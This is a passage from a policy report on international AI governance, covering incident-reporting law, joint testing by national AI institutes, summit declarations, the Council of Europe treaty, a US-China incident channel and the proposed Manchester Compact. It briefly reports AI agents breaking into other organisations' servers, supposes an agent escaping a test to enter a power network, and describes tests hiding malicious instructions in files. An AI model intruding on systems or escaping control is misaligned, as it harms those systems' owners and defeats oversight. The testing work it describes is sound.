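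The last gap is in warning other countries. If a developer reports to California that its agent has entered a server in Brazil, SB 53 requires neither the developer nor the state to warn the Brazilian government. According to Telecompaper, the British government wants to restrict information sharing under its bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Those limits would make a weakness less likely to leak before anyone had fixed it, but they would leave out Japan, South Korea and Brazil.

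### Liability, security and protection for reporters

Even a company that intends to be honest has reasons to delay its report, which may later become evidence in a lawsuit or a criminal investigation. Hugging Face went to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible for the break-in, though its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Early reports can also be incomplete. OpenAI first described the break-in on 21 July and added the four other accounts a week later.

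Legislators can deal with incomplete information by asking for two reports. Under the British bill, the first would contain only basic facts, such as which service the incident affected, and the organisation would have two more days to describe the consequences. Moran's bill would let developers file a first report in good faith and add to it later. This seems better than a long deadline, because the government can start to warn others while the company is still investigating.

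Security is a more difficult concern, since a useful report may describe a flaw that other attackers could exploit. Anthropic said it could not yet release most of its transcripts because it had to protect the affected organisations. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, and Moran's bill would protect sensitive and classified information. But complete secrecy would prevent other developers from learning from incidents. California is due to publish anonymous summaries each year from 2027, which may be too slow to help a company running the same kind of test.

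The Australian parliamentary committee's plan to stop regulators from basing penalties on a company's own report would help limit the company's liability, but the organisation whose system the AI agent entered might still sue.

Employees may know about an incident that their company has not reported. Former employees told the Commons Business Committee that contracts and financial incentives can discourage staff from raising concerns, according to the Society for Computers & Law. SB 53 protects staff who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage such risks. The June draft of the federal bill would have protected anyone at a covered company who reported a violation of federal AI law. That draft might not have protected an engineer who reported a near miss, because the company's silence would not be a violation if it had no duty to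 report the near miss.

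## How do national AI institutes and regulators work together across borders?

Government testing institutes have shared methods, staff time and some results since 2024, mostly under non-binding agreements. They have become better at getting consistent results from the same test. They have made much less progress on who may examine an unreleased model and what anyone must do about the findings.

### The network of institutes

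In November 2024, officials from nine countries and the EU met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The EU takes part through the Commission's AI Office. The members signed a mission statement. Jackson (2024) reports in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* that research on AI-generated content received more than $11 million.

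The members met in San Diego in December 2025 and changed the network's name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain and the United States had already dropped "Safety" from the names of their own institutes that year. Britain also became the network's coordinator.

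The network mainly produces joint tests and advice. After their San Diego meeting, the members agreed that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and state how uncertain the results are. They did not agree on how much to publish when a method could help someone reproduce a dangerous ability, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

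In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first best-practice guidance, which is for outside evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the guidance's subjects, including how to choose tests, make results comparable and draw out a model's full ability. In a separate article, Canada's institute argued for openness about an evaluation's purpose and method, but for withholding test questions on weapons and hacking, and details of how to bypass safeguards.

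### Three joint tests

| Results published | Models | Tasks | Languages | Institutes that ran models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Maths, reading, multilingual questions | 14, in one of the three tests | US, UK, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Harmful requests, hacking | 10 | Singapore, UK, Japan, Australia |
| July 2025 | Unnamed, mostly open models | Fraud, data leaks, hacking | 9 | Singapore, UK, EU AI Office, Australia, France, South Korea |

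In the first exercise, three institutes gave Llama the same school maths problems. Singapore initially scored it at 89.9%, Britain at 94.8% and the United States at 96.4%. After sharing their code and logs, the teams traced the gap to how their software picked out Llama's answers and to limits on the length of its reasoning, and Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

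A reading test produced a wider spread. The American team scored the model at 82.7 out of 100, Singapore at 77.5 and Britain at 73.3. The Americans had spent extra time refining their instructions and had asked the model to reason step by step. Each team had measured the model with a different amount of help, so the differences were not due to mistakes. But if all three countries had set a legal pass mark of 80, the model would have passed in the United States and failed in Singapore and Britain.

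For the second exercise, Singapore and Japan led tests of how AI responds to requests involving privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. The institutes produced about 6,000 translated prompts. An AI model graded the answers, and people fluent in each language checked the grades. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI grader disagreed with the human checkers more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, most often in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15%). An institute that relied on automated grading alone could therefore get a misleading result in its own language without noticing.

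Britain led the hacking tests in that exercise. The members agreed on the prompts beforehand and used Inspect, a testing program AISI had developed, which saved them much of the work of reconciling results. Australia and Japan also repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests of harmful requests to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' short summary, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), gives no scores for these repeats.

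The third exercise covered agents, which act through software tools as well as answering questions. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks per language. Some were requests to commit fraud, and others were harmless tasks with a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page. Depending on the language, the larger model behaved acceptably in 33% to 57% of tasks and the smaller one in 14% to 35%.

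These rates measure both safety and competence, since an agent also failed if it refused or could not complete some of the harmless tasks. Canada's team, which studied Farsi, also found that models sometimes failed to finish a harmful task only because they were bad at using tools in Farsi, so they might become more dangerous as their Farsi improved. The two AI graders disagreed with people in 15% to 41% of cases.

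Britain, Australia and the AI Office ran the hacking part of the third exercise on two openly released models. They changed one setting at a time, and most changes made little difference. Making the output more random made one of the models perform worse, though the report's analysis and summary differ on which one. One puzzle gave the agents the wrong file name, which directly caused four failures in ten attempts. The report presents its main results by model and setting, not by institute, so it does not show whether the three teams would have given the same model similar scores.

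The best evidence on that point is still the 2024 maths test, in which three teams' results were within two percentage points of one another after they compared their code. They could do this because anyone could download the model. None of the three exercises was meant to decide whether a company should release a model, and the second report includes a warning against using its results that way.

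As of October 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no joint exercise published by the network since July 2025. The models its members most want to understand have changed greatly since then.

### Who controls the tests

Adan and colleagues also recorded what each member did in the three exercises. Singapore and Britain led parts of all three and ran the models each time. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. The reports describe no exercise in which Kenya or Canada ran a model. Canada is a rich country, so a lack of money alone does not explain this, and it is unclear from the reports whether either institute wanted a larger role.

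This division of work matters if governments are to rely on the results. An institute that translates questions and checks answers can correct another team's errors, as Kenya's and Canada's staff did. But it may be unable to repeat the test when a developer releases a new model, or to investigate a danger that the leading institutes do not consider urgent.

The United States did not take part in the third exercise, although the hacking tests used code that its own centre had written.

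### Agreements between two institutes

Britain and the United States have had the closest of these partnerships. In April 2024, the two governments signed a memorandum that Transformer describes as an agreement to share research and model testing. Later that year, their institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. In July 2026, they jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3.

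But the memorandum did not guarantee AISI early access to American models. According to ITPro, the White House's September 2026 request to withhold new models came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, not from AISI's American counterpart, and a senior US official defended it on the ground that "they're American companies". Institutes that work very well together can still lose access because of a decision made above them.

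Britain has also made agreements with countries that have no frontier developer:

- **Australia.** The two institutes signed a memorandum in May 2026 to share information on AI capabilities and research findings, and to open the way for staff exchanges. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* does not mention a duty to warn each other of incidents.
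- **Canada.** In October 2026 the governments renewed a partnership from 2024. They plan to develop compatible security standards, explore coordinated evaluations and use Five Eyes intelligence channels for sensitive reports, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*.

On 30 November Prime Minister Burnham went further and said he was opening up AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries. The 10 Downing Street announcement does not specify which countries, or whether they would receive test results, training or AISI's own staff. AISI can easily teach its methods and test open models for anyone, but sharing the results of a confidential test with another government would be harder, because the developer gave the model to AISI and not to that government.

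### What each body may share

A body without statutory powers depends on the terms a developer has accepted. If AISI has promised the developer confidentiality, it must keep that promise when a foreign government asks what it found, or the developer could stop cooperating.

The Commission's AI Office may obtain information that a company would not volunteer, but Article 78 of the AI Act requires it to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential information. The article lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulatory authorities outside the EU if it has an agreement with them that adequately protects confidentiality. Britain's AISI might not qualify even with such an agreement, because it is not a regulator. A British regulator with powers over developers would be more likely to qualify.

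These limits cover secrets, so regulators and institutes can still share methods. The AI Office was one of the three bodies that ran the hacking tests in the network's third exercise (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). Regulators and institutes without powers can test open models together in this way because they don't need a developer's permission.

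### Passing one result from London to Brussels

Suppose AISI tests an unreleased model from Marlow, the imaginary developer, under a voluntary agreement. The model breaks into a simulated company network without help, and AISI wants to warn the AI Office. The detailed terms of developers' agreements with AISI are mostly not public, so the following steps are inferred from what is known about each body.

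1. **Marlow.** AISI needs Marlow's consent unless the testing agreement already allows it to share the result. The British government says AISI shares findings with international counterparts, but Marlow could argue that this means other testing institutes and not a regulator that can fine it.
2. **Anyone who supplied secret material.** If British intelligence staff helped to design the test, they would have to clear the parts that reveal their knowledge. If the American centre took part, AISI would also need its agreement.
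3. **The British government.** Officials in AISI's department would have to approve sending a foreign regulator details that could help an attacker. They might send the conclusion and leave out the method of attack.
4. **The AI Office.** It can receive a warning without Marlow's permission. But AISI would first want it to agree who could read the result, and whether the Commission could use it as evidence in a case.

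Marlow has a good reason to refuse at the first step, since AISI's finding might lead to an EU investigation. But refusing is risky if Marlow has signed the EU's Code of Practice, because it then has to report on the model's risks to the AI Office anyway and would look dishonest if it left out a serious finding.

Once the AI Office knew that a test existed, it could use its own powers to get Marlow's records of the result instead of relying on AISI's copy. It would not need permission from Marlow or AISI, though Marlow could dispute whether those powers apply before release. Even a short warning from AISI, with no confidential detail, could therefore be valuable to a regulator that can demand the details itself.

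### Can shared testing replace shared law?

One practical argument for shared testing is that governments with different laws can use the same measurements. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that governments will achieve "convergence through practice", as shared assessments and standards become market expectations that work much like regulation. The joint exercises give this some support, because after the trouble with Llama in 2024, the institutes agreed on prompts and software in advance and needed less time to interpret the results.

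Schwab and colleagues cite an opposing argument from Chatham House, a British research institute, that serious coordination is impossible while private companies hold the data on what models can do. In September, neither the network nor the memorandum secured Britain's access to new models, which supports that view.

When institutes test a model together, each government still decides what to do about a bad result. Outside the EU, none of the institutes could delay a model's release, even if they all agreed it was dangerous.

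Testing and law are therefore more useful together than as substitutes. Australia plans to require frontier developers to allow independent evaluation, and the EU already requires evaluation of the most capable models. If both accepted the same method, Marlow could satisfy them with one set of tests, and would risk penalties in both markets if it refused. With different methods, Marlow might get conflicting results for the same model and could use the more favourable one to challenge the other.

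## What have governments agreed about frontier AI, and does any of it bind?

Governments have signed many documents about advanced AI since 2023, but almost none create legal obligations. The main exception is a Council of Europe treaty, which was not yet in force in October 2026.

A treaty binds the states that ratify it, but a government breaks no law by ignoring a declaration, which records what governments intend to do. Neither normally binds companies directly. A treaty could oblige Britain to make AI developers report incidents, but developers would not have to report them until British law required it.

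### Four summits

| Summit | Who signed | Main undertakings | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Identify shared risks, base national policies on them, support joint research | No leading AI power |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | Propose thresholds for severe risk before the next summit | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | Make AI open, inclusive, ethical and sustainable | United States, United Kingdom |
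| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations | Widen access to AI, share tools and knowledge voluntarily | No leading AI power |

At the Bletchley summit, the United States and China both signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories also agreed that national approaches might differ, so a country could honour the declaration by issuing only guidance. The summit's most lasting product is probably the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio.

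The ministers in Seoul came closer to a measurable commitment by agreeing to identify the point at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, such as when it could help someone make a chemical weapon or could evade human oversight. Companies at the same summit promised to set their own thresholds. But nobody could enforce the ministers' commitment, and governments had agreed no common thresholds by the time they met in Paris.

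Britain and the United States refused to sign in Paris for different stated reasons. The British government said the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. The United States objected to regulation itself, as Stan (2026) recalls in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*. Both countries signed in New Delhi, where the commitments were voluntary and mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. At that summit, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

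In June 2026 the US government published its own text, the Declaration on AI Opportunity. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who presented it, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

### The Hiroshima code

The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, has a voluntary code for organisations that develop advanced AI. Unlike the summit declarations, the code has a follow-up procedure. G7 leaders published it in October 2023 as part of the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan had started that May. Many of the 11 actions it lists resemble the White House commitments of the same year. More than 50 countries have joined a "Friends Group" that supports the Hiroshima process.

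Since February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has collected reports on how organisations apply the code. Each organisation fills in a questionnaire with seven parts:

1. How it identifies and evaluates risks.
2. How it manages those risks and secures its systems.
3. What it publishes about its models.
4. How it governs itself and handles incidents.
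5. How it marks AI-made content.
6. What safety research it pays for.
7. How its work serves wider human interests.

Twenty organisations reported in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The OECD found that the larger companies used more elaborate tests, such as external red-teaming, and that tools for marking AI-made content were still at an early stage in most organisations.

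The OECD publishes the answers to its questionnaire but does not audit them, and a company that never reports faces no penalty. The questionnaire gives outsiders answers to the same questions from each organisation that reports, which the White House commitments did not. But an organisation can complete it fully and still manage its risks badly.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the EU. It adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024 and opened it to countries from other continents too. The convention covers an AI system's whole life, from design to decommissioning, as CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) explains. A country that ratifies it must, among other things:

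- assess how AI systems could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and reduce the risks;
- consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban;
- give people a way to complain about AI decisions that significantly affect their rights;
- have an effective way to oversee compliance;
- report on its progress to a Conference of the Parties, the meeting of all the countries that have joined.

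These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them, such as a contractor that runs a benefits system. For other private companies, each country chooses whether to apply the convention's principles and obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures". In the declarations reproduced in Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway says it will apply the principles and obligations to private companies, Ukraine chooses other measures without specifying them, and the EU says it will rely on its AI Act.

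The treaty does not cover national defence. Countries also need not apply it to activities that protect national security, although those activities must still respect international human-rights law. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It is debatable whether the break-ins of summer 2026 would meet that condition. An agent that read people's medical records would probably interfere with their privacy, but one that took a company's code might not interfere with anyone's human rights. The convention is much better suited to regulating an unfair welfare algorithm than a model that could help to make a weapon.

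Twenty countries and the EU had signed the convention by October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, according to the same Dutch government database. Only the EU had ratified it. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced.

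The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Even if Norway, Switzerland, Britain and Japan all ratified on the same day, the treaty would not take effect for another three months.

Signing a treaty has a small legal effect even before ratification. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains that, under the general law of treaties, a signatory must not defeat a treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. The Hungarian article draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of binding law but for now works mainly as a signal. Governments get credit for supporting human rights when they sign, but ratifying brings parliamentary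 votes, legal reviews and, later, scrutiny from other countries.

### The United Nations panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI, neither of which can make rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. They review existing research and publish an annual summary, but under their mandate they must not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting for governments and others, with sessions scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal only with non-military AI.

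The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States was one of the two.

The panel cannot examine developers' unreleased models, so it will usually know less about the newest systems than AISI does. But AISI is one country's institute, and a government in Africa or Latin America may have more confidence in conclusions that its own experts helped write.

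### What Washington and Beijing agreed

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for frontier AI, agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. However, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

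The two governments then published slightly different accounts, which ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "By" November 2026 | "In" November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

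The name partly reflects Trump's dislike of the term "artificial intelligence". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi had agreed on the new term, but the Chinese text does not use it. The difference could matter if an official argued that an incident was outside the channel because the system involved was not superintelligent. The published sentences do not define an incident, set a deadline for a warning or require either side to answer one.

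By November the plans had grown a little. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He described the channel as still being established. After Trump and Xi met again that month in China, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. The agreement sounds broader than Xi and President Biden's 2024 affirmation that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it is easier to deny because it is unwritten.

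A channel could still prevent a serious mistake. If an American developer's AI agent escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese power company's network, officials in Beijing might take it for an attack by the US military. A quick call from Washington could persuade them otherwise, but the US government would have to know what had happened, and no federal law clearly requires the developer to report it.

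### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants a wider agreement. Prime Minister Burnham told the UN in September that he would put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, which brings together 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. The Manchester Compact has four principles, according to 10 Downing Street:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
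2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
4. AI serves the public good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026. Britain then takes over the presidency, and leaders are meant to agree the Compact at the summit on 27 and 28 November 2027 (Cabinet Office, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*, 2026). Burnham has said that the world cannot wait that long to act.

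The detailed talks will probably start slowly. The Greek news site Enikos, relaying a Politico investigation, reports that officials expect no separate session on AI in Miami. Britain first wants agreement on technical standards, which the companies could largely police themselves. A formal agreement on regulation would come second, if at all. Andrew Strait, who worked at AISI until August, told Politico that fully developed standards would take years. Lord Clement-Jones, who supports tougher AI law, said the four principles needed a lot of work, and a Labour MP complained that the Chinese and American governments had no idea what Britain wanted.

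American opposition is the largest obstacle. The G20 works by consensus, so any member can keep a sentence out of its final text, and in September the White House said it would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Canada planned to argue the opposite, according to Stan. In November, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reports. Gold (2026) contrasts his attitude even with Xi's in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*. When The Economist asked Burnham whether Britain could bring the United States and China together on AI, he said it "feels challenging", according to Hornung's *Burnham: Putin not invited to next year's G20*.

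The United States may be open to a shared test, since it has agreed to talk to China about testing models before release. It could accept such a test while still objecting to a new international regulator. Trump would therefore find the first stage of the British plan easier to accept than the second.

If consensus fails, Britain could form what The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) calls a "regulatory coalition of the willing". Its members could set the same conditions for selling a model in their countries. A developer might find it easier to ignore Britain's market alone than the combined markets of Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU. The US government would probably object to such a coalition too.

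King Charles has persuaded AI companies to support accountability principles, which he launched on 4 December. The principles are the industry's own, and The National reports that they are not meant to shape future regulation.

### An atomic energy agency for AI?

Some people want an institution with much more power than the G20. In May 2023 OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international authority that could inspect the most powerful AI projects, require audits and restrict deployment. They based it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

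Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country without nuclear weapons must declare its nuclear material. IAEA inspectors then count the material, seal containers, install cameras and take samples. If they find something the country can't explain, the agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council. Under a similar system for AI, countries would declare their largest data centres and training runs, and inspectors would check that the chips had been used only for the declared work.

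The comparison with nuclear arms control is strongest for training. A frontier model needs huge numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make, and a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide. The comparison is weakest once a model exists, because anyone who steals its weights can copy them onto a few drives, whereas plutonium is difficult to produce and dangerous to move. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for a given ability, so inspectors would have to watch more data centres each year, including smaller ones. The same chips can train a dangerous model or forecast the weather, so counting chips alone would show little about how they are being used.

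The political objection is harder to answer. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons, and they accept only limited inspections. An AI agency would have to begin with the United States and China, where the frontier developers are. Both would fear that inspectors might leak military or commercial secrets, and the US government already rejects far weaker bodies. The nuclear system also took a long time to build. The IAEA dates from 1957, and the treaty took effect in 1970. It still did not stop North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

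Supporters can reply that the IAEA has made secret weapons programmes riskier and slower without preventing all of them, and that an AI agency could be worth having even if it also missed some violations. That is a fair argument, but it depends on the two leading countries letting inspectors in.

### Does national or international law come first?

One view is that governments need an international agreement before any of them passes a strict law. Al Bayan argues in its report on the Compact that models and companies cross borders, and that different national rules leave gaps. If Britain alone limited AI research that runs without human approval, a developer could move the work to another country. Britain would lose the jobs and the risk would remain, so each government can wait for the others to act first.

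The opposing view is that a government cannot promise what it has no power to deliver. If Britain signed the Manchester Compact, it would endorse the principle that independent experts can check how developers manage their risks, but it still could not make a developer give those experts access.

The Council of Europe's treaty offers some evidence for this second view, but not much, because only the EU has ratified it. The EU already had a detailed AI statute and could declare that it would implement the treaty through that statute. British governments, too, normally wait to ratify a treaty until Parliament has passed any legislation needed to comply with it, because treaties do not change British law by themselves. The EU's ratification also shows a limit of the national route, since an agreement that a government can meet with its existing law may change little at home.

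Burnham cited the 2008 financial crisis as a precedent. He told the UN that small G20 working groups had agreed principles that each country then put into practice, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026). The international banking standards that followed had no legal force in themselves and worked, as far as they did, because national regulators already had statutory powers over banks or soon received them. The example supports agreeing the content of rules internationally, because doing so reduced each country's fear that its banks would be at a disadvantage, but it is a poor argument for delaying national powers.

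A country loses little by requiring incident reports or outside tests before other countries do, since these take a large developer days or weeks and the information is useful even if no other government collects it. But a country that alone limits how fast companies may develop AI slows its own companies while its rivals carry on. Such limits first need an agreement that includes at least the United States and China, and each country would also need a law to enforce its side.

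The second principle of the Manchester Compact, that developers should report incidents quickly, is one of the easier ones to implement. Parliament could make it a legal duty before the leaders arrive in November 2027, and Britain would then be asking other governments to adopt a rule it already enforced.
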